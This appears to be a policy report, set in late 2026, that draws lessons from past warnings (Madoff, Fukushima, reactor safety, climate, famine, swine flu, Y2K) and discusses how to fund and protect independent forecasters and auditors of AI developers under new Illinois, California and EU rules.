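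One of Markopolos's tests used only public figures. Madoff claimed to own shares in large companies and to limit his risk with a matching amount of stock index options. In the March 2001 version, published in the SEC's *Requested Files* (2001), Markopolos multiplied the 102,745 call options outstanding on the Chicago exchange by 100 and by the index level of 776.75, which gives about $8 billion. He thought Madoff managed at least $3 billion, so Madoff would have needed more than a third of all the outstanding options, and traders would have noticed. Madoff had also reported only three losing months out of 87, while the market had 26.

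Markopolos had interests of his own. His employer wanted him to copy Madoff's strategy so that it could compete for clients, and he told the SEC that he deserved any reward for uncovering fraud. He also admitted that he had no inside knowledge and labelled part of his evidence hearsay.

SEC staff used Markopolos's motives against him. In November 2005, an SEC examiner, Lamore (2005), wrote in *Resubmitted Madoff SEC Meeting.doc* that Markopolos wanted to make money from exposing the alleged fraud and was on "a fishing expedition". Markopolos had already addressed this in the message Lamore was forwarding, where he noted that the SEC's reward scheme basically covered only insider trading. He had adjusted his text in case Madoff was illegally trading ahead of customers' orders, which might have qualified for a reward, but he thought a Ponzi scheme was more likely, and that would have earned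 him nothing.

After Madoff confessed in December 2008, the SEC's inspector general, H. David Kotz, investigated the agency's handling of him. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009) lists six substantive complaints since 1992, including one from Markopolos, and two sceptical articles. The SEC had carried out two investigations and three examinations but never confirmed Madoff's trades with an independent third party. One team drafted a letter requesting trading data but did not send it because the data would take too long to review. Another official asked a financial institution about Madoff's trades, learned that there had been none in the period, and did not follow up. Two offices examined Madoff at the same time without knowing it until he told one of them.

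Madoff's records would have been easy to check. According to Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff*, one client account's statement for January 2005 listed $2.5 billion in shares of large American companies, while the company that holds such shares for the industry had less than $18 million in Madoff's account. In an e-mail later forwarded as *$30 Billion Equity Derivatives Hedge Fund Fraud in New York* (2009), Markopolos told the SEC that an investor had compared Madoff's trade tickets with the exchanges' public record, found that none matched, and withdrawn his money.

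Kotz found no evidence that a financial tie to Madoff had influenced the SEC staff. They were independent of him but inexperienced, and they believed his answers. Their failed examinations also did harm, because Madoff told hesitant clients that the SEC had examined him, and some invested for that reason. A weak outside review of an AI developer could mislead customers and legislators in the same way.

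### Rajan's warning about banks

Markopolos made a claim about the present that anyone with the right records could check, whereas Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, warned about something that might happen. Speaking in August 2005 at the annual meeting of central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, he stressed that the views were his own. In *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, Rajan (2005) argued that the way investment managers were paid encouraged them to take risks that rarely go wrong but are disastrous when they do.

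Suppose a manager finds an investment that earns 2% more than his rivals' in 19 years out of 20 and loses 50% in the other. On average it loses 0.6% a year. But he has a 60% chance of beating his rivals for ten years in a row and collecting a bonus each time. If his rivals buy it too, none will look worse than the others when it fails. Rajan also doubted that banks could supply cash in a crisis as they had before, since they now relied on the same markets to limit their own risks.

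Rajan concluded that these changes might create a "greater (albeit still small) probability of a catastrophic meltdown". He gave no percentage or date, so his conclusion is consistent with the 2008 crisis but would also have been consistent with 20 years without a crisis. He deserves credit mainly for describing the mechanism, because hidden risks, herding and a shortage of cash all played large parts in the crisis.

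Rajan's audience was unconvinced. Kohn (2005), in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper*, replied as a governor of the Federal Reserve, America's central bank. He defended its chairman Alan Greenspan's belief that private interest and new technology generally make people better off in a stable economy. The Week's *How an Indian predicted at Jackson Hole a future danger* (2026) repeats a story that Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called the warnings misguided or "luddite".

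A speaker in the Kansas City Fed's *General Discussion* (2005) compared finance with transport. The speaker said that people have come to depend on planes and trains run by others, and the worst accidents have grown larger, but few would want to go back. This was a fair reply to anyone who wanted to undo financial innovation, but Rajan didn't want that and had said that innovation had made the world much better off. The comparison also missed his main worry, that one bank's losses can ruin other banks, because a plane crash doesn't usually bring down other planes.

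Rajan gave no probability, so his critics could agree that a meltdown was possible and still do nothing. If he had given a 10% chance of one within five years, they would have had to say whether they thought it was lower, and why. He did propose a remedy, which was to make managers invest some of their own wealth alongside their clients'.

### The tsunami at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami of about 14 metres flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), had built defences for waves of about 6 metres.

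In 2002 a Japanese government panel of seismologists estimated a 20% chance that an earthquake causing a great tsunami would strike somewhere along the trench off northeastern Japan within 30 years. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami from such an earthquake could reach up to 15.7 metres at the company's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. TEPCO asked a committee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question further and did not raise its sea defences to that level in the meantime. It presented the figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

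A second warning came from geology. Sand deposits showed that a tsunami in the year 869, known as Jogan, had reached far inland. In June 2009, Yukinobu Okamura, a tsunami specialist at a government research institute, asked a regulatory panel why it had ignored this evidence. According to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International, the regulator accepted TEPCO's interim safety review that July, on the understanding that the company would respond to further research on Jogan. TEPCO then searched for deposits from November 2009 to March 2010, and in January 2011 it reported finding none in the south of Fukushima prefecture.

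More research was a defensible response to uncertain evidence, but TEPCO and the regulator set no deadline for a decision. They could also have taken cheaper steps while they waited, such as moving backup generators to higher ground.

The inquiry commissioned by Japan's parliament (NAIIC) called the accident a "profoundly manmade disaster". Japanese courts have disagreed about whether executives should have foreseen it. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO 13 trillion yen, but a higher court reversed this in 2025. Other judges acquitted former executives of criminal negligence. Much of the argument was about whether the 2002 forecast had been reliable enough to require action. If judges disagree about this after the disaster, executives could reasonably have been unsure before it, though the company's own calculation gave them a strong reason to prepare.

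TEPCO's private figure was much closer to the truth than its public position. The oil company Exxon had a similar record. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) found that most of the warming forecasts Exxon's scientists made between 1977 and 2003 were accurate, while the company publicly cast doubt on climate science. Outsiders may therefore learn more by getting access to a company's internal forecasts than by building a rival model.

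### The review of the Reactor Safety Study

The 1975 study of reactor accidents, which added up the chances of many small failures, drew criticism as soon as it was published. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had recruited the engineer Norman Rasmussen to lead the study. The study estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. Its public summary compared the danger from 100 reactors with that from falling meteorites.

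Morris Udall, who chaired the responsible House committee, wrote to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) with doubts about the study, particularly its summary. In July 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. They included Frank von Hippel, a critic of the study, and Walter Loewenstein, who worked for the power industry's research institute, so neither side could easily dismiss the result.

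*Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) praised the method but not the confidence of its users. Lewis explained on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that the group had no reason to think the study's risk estimate was too high or too low, but was sure the study had greatly understated the uncertainty.

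The NRC responded within five months, issuing a policy statement and instructions to its staff on 18 January 1979 (NRC 1979). It withdrew its endorsement of the summary and no longer treated the overall risk figure as reliable. Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a stuck valve and a series of operator errors. The Lewis group had not predicted an accident, and the NRC's response came too late to change much at the plant, but the NRC had stopped vouching for a reassuring number before the accident happened.

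EPRI, the power industry's research institute, disagreed with the group about the study's risk estimate. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study had most likely overstated the risk, and could have understated it by no more than a factor of four. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 years in total, which at the study's rate implies 0.7 meltdowns. Accidents had melted cores at three power plants: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Three is about four times the expected number, or roughly EPRI's limit. But the study covered only two American designs, and three accidents are too few to determine the rate, so it remains uncertain, much as Lewis had said.

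### Climate projections

Climate scientists have the best long record of public numerical warnings. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Zeke Hausfather and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the temperatures that followed. Ten were consistent with the observed warming.

A climate projection combines a forecast of how much greenhouse gas people will emit with a model of how the climate responds, so modellers can be right about the physics and wrong about the emissions. For example, the middle scenario that the NASA scientist James Hansen published in 1988 overestimated later warming by about 50%, mostly because he had expected more methane and other gases than people released. To test the physics separately, Hausfather and colleagues also compared projected and observed warming per unit of extra heat trapped. By that measure,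 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with what happened.

This separation was possible because the modellers had published their assumptions. AI forecasters could do the same by stating the levels of computing power, spending and regulation they assumed for each estimate of harm. If a forecast turned out wrong, readers could then see whether the forecaster had misjudged the technology or the response to it.

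Governments fund most climate science, and critics have accused researchers of exaggerating to win grants. There is little support for this in the record, since some projections were too high and others too low. But climate modellers, like pollution auditors, get far more feedback than people who forecast an AI catastrophe.

### Famine and the price of metals

Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University, opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by claiming that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. He wrote that this would happen "in spite of any crash programs", so he could not later say that the warning had prevented the famine. Famines in that decade killed a few million people. New wheat and rice varieties raised harvests faster than the population grew.

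Ehrlich had no financial tie to the food industry, understood population biology, and gave a number and a deadline. He was still wrong by a factor of perhaps a hundred. His precision made the error easy to see, though later editions of his book extended the deadline to include the 1980s.

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity would keep resources plentiful, offered to bet on their prices. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. Simon would pay the difference if the total price, adjusted for inflation, had risen by September 1990, and Ehrlich and his colleagues would pay it if the price had fallen. All five metals became cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

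The result of the bet depended heavily on its dates. *Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) calculated who would have won the same bet over every ten-year period since 1900, and found that Ehrlich would have won about 61% of them. The investor Jeremy Grantham worked out that if the bet had run from 1980 to 2011, Simon would have lost on four of the five metals.

Metal prices were also a poor test of the original disagreement. They can rise because China is building cities or fall because of a recession, and neither change is much evidence about famine. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider proposed a new bet on 15 trends, such as temperature and the amount of cropland per person. Simon declined because he wanted to bet on human welfare directly, and the two sides never agreed on a measurement that would settle their argument.

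### Swine flu and the year 2000 bug

In early 1976 a new strain of flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one. It resembled the virus then blamed for the 1918 pandemic. David Sencer, who led the government's Center for Disease Control, wrote of a "strong possibility" that the strain would spread widely the next winter, and President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate everyone in the country. No pandemic followed, and the government stopped the vaccinations in December because some of the roughly 45 million people vaccinated had developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis. The vaccine probably caused about one extra case per 100,000 people.

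Acting on a warning can be a sound decision even if the warning turns out to be a false alarm. Suppose the chance of a pandemic was only 2%, that it would have killed 100,000 Americans, and that vaccination would have saved half of them. The programme would then have saved 1,000 lives on average, compared with about 30 deaths from the side effect.

The government could instead have made the vaccine, stored it and waited to see whether the virus spread. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg studied the decision for a later health secretary. *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), their report, describes how Russell Alexander, a member of the advisory committee, asked what evidence should move the government from storing the vaccine to using it. His colleagues did not pursue the question. As months passed without cases outside Fort Dix, officials had no agreed point at which to reconsider.

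The warning about the year 2000 bug had a more certain deadline than any other warning here. Many programs stored years as two digits, so they might read 2000 as 1900. Organisations in the United States alone spent about $100 billion on repairs, and few serious failures followed when the date came. In one, a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave 154 of them wrong risk results for Down's syndrome.

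Nobody can say with confidence how much of that money was necessary. Countries that spent much less, such as Italy, also had few serious problems, which suggests waste. However, they relied less on old custom-built systems and benefited from repairs that foreign software companies had already made. Consultants who sold the repairs had a reason to exaggerate the danger.

Owners could check the warning themselves, though, by setting a test system's clock forward to 2000 and seeing what broke. A record of the faults found in such tests would be a better basis for grading the warning than how little went wrong on 1 January, because little would have gone wrong whether the repairs had succeeded or the warning had been a false alarm.

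### How histories of warnings choose their cases

Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy's *Warnings* (2017) examines experts whom the authorities ignored before a disaster. Clarke and Eddy look for traits these experts share, so that leaders can recognise the next one. Their past cases include Markopolos, Okamura and Meredith Whitney, a bank analyst who warned about Citigroup in 2007. Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism official, had himself warned about al-Qaeda before September 2001.

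They chose each past case because the disaster had happened and someone had predicted it. A sample like this can show how often authorities missed a good warning, but not how often a similar warning is wrong. Suppose experts issue 1,000 serious warnings, of which 20 come true. Detailed data support 16 of the 20 true warnings and 588 of the 980 false ones. Someone who studied only the 20 true warnings would find that 80% had detailed data behind them. But only 16 of the 604 warnings with such data came true, or 2.6%, compared with 2% of all warnings.

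Whitney's later record shows the problem. In December 2010 she predicted 50 to 100 large defaults by American cities and other local borrowers, worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Defaults the following year totaled a small fraction of that amount.

The second half of *Warnings* is a better test because Clarke and Eddy chose its seven experts before anyone knew whether their warnings would come true. The experts include Laurie Garrett, who warned about pandemics, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned about AI. COVID-19 arrived three years after the book was published, but a pandemic was likely to come eventually. Most of the seven warnings also have no deadline, so successes will be easier to count than failures.

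In the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. They judged that only four really were false alarms: the swine flu programme, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and a disease of American maize.

The finding of four out of 88 is good evidence that critics misuse the phrase "false alarm", but it doesn't mean that 95% of warnings are right. Hansen and Tickner started from accusations, and people who dislike a regulation may call it a false alarm whatever the evidence. They also counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on the warning and later evidence had shown that the danger was not real. This excluded alarms that led to no regulation, like most predictions of doom, and cases where scientists still disagreed.

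Hausfather and colleagues used a sounder method. They looked for published projections that included both a temperature and the assumptions behind it, so they could include failed projections as easily as successful ones. A historian could study other warnings in a similar way by taking every submission to one regulator in one year and recording how each one turned out. The SEC received hundreds of thousands of tips and complaints a year in Madoff's time, and nobody has checked how many of the others looked as convincing as Markopolos's.

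Until someone does such a study, traits of the warner are a weak guide to who is right. Ehrlich was more independent of the industry he criticised than Markopolos was of his, and the officials who feared swine flu had better evidence than Rajan. But specific claims and open data do help other people find out sooner whether a warning is true. Markopolos's calculations showed the SEC what to check, and people could see that Ehrlich was wrong because he had set a deadline.

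### The duty to answer

In several of these cases, the people who received a warning never had to explain why they rejected it. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General, the SEC's New York office decided not to investigate Markopolos's 2001 submission one day after receiving it. Kotz proposed that the SEC record why staff had or had not acted on each tip and who had made the decision. He also proposed deadlines and a review by someone who knew the subject. If an official had been required to explain in writing how Madoff's options could exist, they would have needed to count them.

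A duty to answer warnings is also useful when a warning is false, because the recipient can answer it without acting on it. If the government had replied in writing to Alexander's question about the vaccine, it might have set a number of new cases below which it would keep the doses in storage. In 1998 the SEC told listed companies to disclose how prepared they were for the year 2000, which helped investors separate serious problems from sales talk.

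Some official safety recommendations require a response. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, cannot order changes, but the Secretary of Transportation must reply to its recommendations in writing within 90 days and give reasons for rejecting any. In England and Wales, anyone who receives a coroner's report on how to prevent future deaths has 56 days to respond. Many of these replies arrive late or not at all, so someone needs to enforce the duty to respond.

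The reply to a warning also has to address the evidence. NASA officials answered the figures on rocket failures only by asserting that a crewed vehicle had to be safer. A useful reply would give the recipient's own probability, the data behind it and the evidence that would change the decision. It would also set a date for reviewing that decision, which might have stopped TEPCO from studying the tsunami risk indefinitely.

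Answering every warning would be expensive. If an AI regulator received 2,000 warnings a year and spent five hours on each, it would need about six full-time staff, or about 600 if it received 200,000. It could limit the duty to answer to warnings that name a specific harm, a deadline and evidence that someone else can check. Markopolos's submission would have met the evidence requirement, and it would have needed no deadline because it described a fraud already under way. Rajan would have had to add a date and a number to his warning.

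*Conclusion* (Suzuki, 2026) describes a Japanese commission's review, ten years after Fukushima, of what the government, the regulator and TEPCO had done with the recommendations of the country's earlier inquiries.

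## How could forecasters be paid and protected without the developers?

Independent forecasters need money that the developers they assess cannot withdraw. Governments, insurers, donors and even the assessed industries have provided such money in other fields, but each arrangement gives another party some influence over the assessor. Illinois and California passed laws on AI audits in 2026, but both let developers choose and pay their auditors, and neither funds forecasts.

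### The price of an unwelcome report

Suppose an unwelcome report raises the chance that an evaluator loses $500,000 of a developer's business next year from 10% to 50%. Reporting honestly then costs the evaluator $200,000 on average.

One remedy is to punish dishonesty. Suppose a regulator repeats a random 20% of evaluations, and each repeat reliably exposes an evaluator who softened the findings. The penalty must then be at least $1 million to offset the pressure, because a 20% chance of paying $1 million is an expected loss of $200,000. If a repeat exposes only half of the softened reports, the penalty must be at least $2 million. A non-profit with $300,000 in the bank cannot pay either amount, so the larger penalty would deter it little more than the smaller one.

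Penalties work even less well for forecasts. A forecaster who believes a risk is 5% can write 3%, and a reviewer who reads the same evidence may find both numbers reasonable. If reviewers check 20% of forecasts and catch 10% of the softened ones they check, a forecaster who softens a forecast has a 2% chance of getting caught, and the penalty would have to be $10 million to deter them.

The other remedy is to let a third party decide who does next year's work. The evaluator's report then doesn't affect its chance of getting the $500,000, so the pressure disappears without anyone having to detect dishonesty. Some of that pressure can return if the third party avoids evaluators whom the industry dislikes. If an unwelcome report raised the chance of losing the work by five percentage points, honesty would cost the evaluator an average of $25,000. A 20% chance of a back-check, with a $125,000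 penalty for dishonesty, would offset that.

### Where the money could come from

| Arrangement | Path of the money | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Levy and pool | Developers pay a fund, which assigns and pays assessors | The legislature or a court |
| Government budget | Taxpayers fund an agency, which employs or hires assessors | Ministers and legislators, at each budget |
| Endowment | Donors pay once, and the investment income pays forecasters | Almost nobody, unless the investments fail |
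| Insurers and investors | Customers buy forecasts to price policies or shares | Each customer |
| Scored prizes | A sponsor pays a platform, which pays forecasters by score | The sponsor, after each round |
| Disclosure awards | Fines fill a fund, which pays people who reported the offence | The regulator, by not bringing a case |

A levy with random assignment would work like this:

1. A law sets a yearly budget for outside assessment, and each developer pays a share in proportion to its revenue. If five developers earned $150 billion between them, a budget of $30 million would cost them 0.02% of it.
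2. The money goes to a fund whose board the developers cannot appoint or dismiss.
3. The fund keeps a list of qualified assessors and draws one at random for each task, or several for a forecast.
4. It pays them a flat fee, and pays other people to check their work.

The law should fix the total budget, not the rate. If it fixed the rate at 0.02%, the assessors' income would grow with the industry, and a forecaster who persuaded governments to halt AI development would reduce her own pay.

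Part of this system already exists in Illinois, where the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to pay its share of the state's cost of administering the law. The money goes to the state's emergency management agency, though, and each developer still hires its own auditor.

The European Union also charges the largest online platforms for the cost of supervising them. In September 2025 an EU court annulled the fees for Meta and TikTok because the European Commission had set out the calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act. The court left the fees in place while the Commission corrected the error, but the case shows that a company can challenge a levy without disputing any particular finding.

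The Health Effects Institute in Boston, which studies air pollution, has combined industry and public money since 1980. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry each provide about half of its core budget. When industry groups disputed two studies that linked fine dust to early deaths, the institute had an independent team reanalyse the data. In 2000 the team largely confirmed the studies' findings, even though carmakers had little reason to want that result. This single case suggests that industry money need not decide the result when it passes through a separate institution and a second funder matches it.

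A government can pay assessors without money from developers, as Britain and the US do through their AI institutes. The main danger is political. The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study the likely effects of new technologies, and a new majority stopped funding it in 1995. Governments also have a stake in the AI industry. President Trump sees the industry as critical to global competition and as an engine for the American stock market, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A government forecaster who predicts a disaster could therefore displease her employer as well as the developers.

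An endowment offers the most protection from outside pressure. If a fund can safely spend 4% of its value each year, $125 million would pay for a forecasting institute with a $5 million annual budget indefinitely. Epoch AI's $22.7 million grant, if endowed, would provide only about $900,000 a year. Jackson and colleagues argue that progress in AI risk modelling will depend partly on institutions that can maintain and update their models, which is hard to do on two-year grants.

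No AI forecasting body appears to have an endowment on this scale. The trustees of such an endowment would answer to nobody, so they could keep paying a poor forecaster or choose successors who share their views about AI. They would also need to watch the investments, because an ordinary fund of American shares holds a lot of AI companies, and a forecast that frightened investors could reduce the institute's income.

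Insurers have a direct reason to want accurate forecasts, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk and lose customers if they overestimate it. American car insurers pay for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which buys cars and crash-tests them. When it introduced a new frontal crash test in 2012, only three of the first 11 luxury cars tested did well, and carmakers redesigned later models. The carmakers could not prevent the testing, because anyone can buy a car from a dealer. Insurers could not test unreleased AI models in the same way, because those models are not for sale.

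The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, already combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. But insurers care mainly about losses they would have to pay for. Suppose a developer has a policy that pays at most $100 million, and each year the developer has a 1% chance of a $50 million accident and a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that does $500 billion of damage.

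| | Expected damage | Expected cost to the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Catastrophe | $500 million | $100,000 |

The catastrophe makes up 99.9% of the expected damage but only a sixth of the insurer's expected cost. If the insurer's forecaster missed it, the premium would be just $100,000 too low. Insurers can also leave the market, and in late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI losses from ordinary business policies. Insurance is therefore better suited to funding forecasts of frequent, moderate harms than forecasts of catastrophes.

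Investors face a similar limit, since they can lose no more than they paid for their shares. Before a share sale like Anthropic's, they might buy forecasts of lawsuits, accidents and new regulation, but they would have less reason to pay for forecasts of harm to everyone else.

Some platforms, such as Metaculus, already offer scored prizes for AI questions. These prizes have the faults of other contests, and they also pay only after the questions resolve. Someone who forecasts events in 2030 has to live on other income until then, and many people with the right expertise and a good income work for AI companies. Prizes are also no use for forecasts of extinction.

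Since 2010, the American financial regulator, the SEC, has offered people 10% to 30% of the money collected when their original information leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in penalties. An outsider can qualify by analysing public data in a way that reveals something new. Markopolos's calculations about Madoff's options would have fitted this description, but Congress created the scheme only after Madoff's arrest.

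An employee of an AI company could use the SEC scheme now if the company had misled investors about a danger. No equivalent exists for breaches of AI safety law, and one would be weak because the fines are small. In Illinois, the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. At the SEC's rates, the largest possible award would be $900,000, and a senior employee may own shares worth far more than that.

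Disclosure awards can encourage false or trivial accusations, and an employee might let an offence grow before reporting it to get a larger award. These awards pay only for evidence that somebody has broken a rule, so a forecaster who correctly warns of a legal but dangerous practice would earn nothing.

### Protections besides money

Forecasters who are paid by others can still depend on developers for access, jobs, friends and tools. The simplest protection is to ban assessors from owning shares in the companies they assess, and to make anyone with a close personal tie to a company withdraw from assessing it. These rules should cover spouses, because a husband's shares give his wife nearly the same reason to judge the company leniently. The rules are harder to follow in a small organisation. If four of a team's five biology specialists used to work for a developer or are married to someone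 who does, only one is left to assess it.

A cooling-off period makes people wait before moving between an assessor and a company it assesses. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the California law and its earlier drafts, one of which banned auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law lets them take one as soon as the audit ends, but they may not seek or discuss a job with the company during the audit. An audit firm also may not assign anyone who, during the previous 12 months, had an important role at the company in the subject of the audit.

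The dropped rule would have reduced an auditor's incentive to go easy on a company she hopes to work for. But it would only have delayed when she could take the job, and it could have deterred specialists who wanted to remain free to work for such companies. A ban of a few months for junior staff and a year or more for the people who sign the report would deter fewer specialists.

Assessors also need a right to publish. A contract could set a date after which the assessor may publish even if the developer objects. To keep a passage secret, the developer would have to persuade a neutral referee before that date. The Illinois General Assembly instead made the developer responsible for publishing the audit report, and its act gives the auditor no right to publish it separately.

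The next best protection is for developers to state what they have removed. Laws in Illinois and California require them to describe and explain each redaction, as far as secrecy allows. Most usefully, assessors could add whether they think the missing passages would change a reader's conclusion, as METR has done for some of its own reports. Assessors could also announce every assessment in a public register when it begins, as medical researchers do with clinical trials, so that readers would know if a company withdrew.

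Researchers who test public models without a contract can lose their accounts or face legal action. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that developers' terms of use often forbid the tests that reveal dangerous behaviour, because these tests look like misuse. They propose that developers promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow set rules, and not to suspend their accounts. Such a promise is weaker than a law, since a developer can change its terms. Forecasters who publish unflattering probabilities may also need protection from lawsuits meant to silence critics. Many American states have laws that let courts dismiss such cases quickly.

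Access should not depend on the developer's goodwill either, as METR's still does. In the EU, approved researchers can ask a national regulator to order a large online platform to hand over data on certain risks, and the platform cannot refuse merely because it dislikes the study. Independent researchers have no comparable right to see an AI developer's internal models or safety data.

### What the law requires so far

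Earlier state laws and the EU's AI Act mostly require developers to describe how they assess their own risks. Illinois also requires developers to arrange outside checks. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from transparency to verification.

| Law or agreement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
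| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Yearly audits compulsory from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Developer, if it wants one | Developer | State must set criteria by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Developer, if it wants or needs one | Developer | Auditors must register from 2029 |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | European Commission | Powers in force since 2 August 2026 |
| White House accord | Developer | Not specified | Voluntary, signed 29 September 2026 |

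The Illinois law had support from both parties. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. The governor signed it on 6 July, making Illinois the first state to require independent safety audits of the most advanced models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The auditor sees unredacted documents and must list its staff and their conflicts of interest. Its fee cannot depend on the result. The developer has 30 days to publish the report, and may remove trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security. The state's Attorney General also has a right only to the redacted version.

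Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a "financial interest" in the other, but the act doesn't define the phrase. It clearly covers shares, but it is less clear whether it covers Accenture's position as a large customer of the developer it evaluates, or the free tokens that METR receives. A developer that fails to have an audit risks a fine of up to $1 million for the first violation, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes.

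California's two laws are weaker. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both on 9 September, and CIO Dive describes them as a framework for independent audits, which nobody has to use. SB 813 requires a state agency to approve "independent verification organizations" with expertise in AI risk. These organizations may charge the companies they assess market rates but may not link the fee to the result. They must report each year on their methods and on any changes in their funding that affect their independence.

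CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) also shows how legislators weakened the legal protection that certification would give developers. Under the original plan, a developer sued over harm could have used an approved organisation's certificate for its model as a defence. A later draft turned this into a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, a court may consider an audit but need not accept it as proof. The change makes certification less attractive to developers, but it also gives them less reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

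AB 1405 creates the public register of auditors. In its analysis of an earlier version, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill "neither mandates audits nor prescribes how audits are to be carried out". The final law is similar, though it sets minimum standards. Auditors must state in their reports what they did not assess and where they lacked access, but they give those reports to the company, not the public. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register.

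The European Commission has the strongest powers. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model when a company's documents are insufficient or to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole. It can appoint independent experts to do this and demand access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission chooses when to use these powers, so a model may never be evaluated this way.

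The signatories to the White House accord promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, whose reports would go to a committee of independent directors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor or common testing method. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the commitments at length, and none of those it quotes requires a company to publish the auditor's findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord leaves open the possibility of making the measures law.

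None of these arrangements pays an outsider to forecast. An Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has obeyed the act, including by following its own published safety framework. If the developer committed to a yearly forecast in that framework, the auditor would check that it had made one, but not whether the forecast was any good. The act also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. In principle, this ban could apply to a reassuring forecast that the developer's own staff did not believe.

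The EU comes closest to requiring forecasts. Developers that sign its voluntary code of practice agree to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds their next risk threshold. They can give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code does not define the "state of the art" risk modelling that developers are also asked to do. The developers make these forecasts themselves and define their own thresholds, so one could drop a risk category, as OpenAI did with persuasion. The Commission could still store the estimates and publish scores once the dates pass.

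Congress may change the American rules in 2027. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July with a sponsor from each party, would have stopped states from adding their own audit duties. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would preserve stronger state laws. The full text was still not public ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, criticized another bill with a three-year limit on state laws, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

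The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, taking the House by 259 seats to 173 according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But Trump can veto their bills, and the scope and timing of any new law are uncertain, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If Congress requires audits at least as strict as those in Illinois, the state can let developers comply with the federal law instead.

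### Proposals from audit bodies

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit founded by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, wants compulsory audits for every developer of the most advanced models. Its policy director, Nat Purser, told AP that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful because it is more difficult to understand why they act as they do.

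*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they monitor the company continuously, using methods meant to work even if it tries to deceive them. Readers could tell from the level how thorough an audit was. Insurers could charge developers less for reaching a higher level, and large customers could refuse to buy from those below a certain level. Developers would then have a reason to accept audits even if no law required them.

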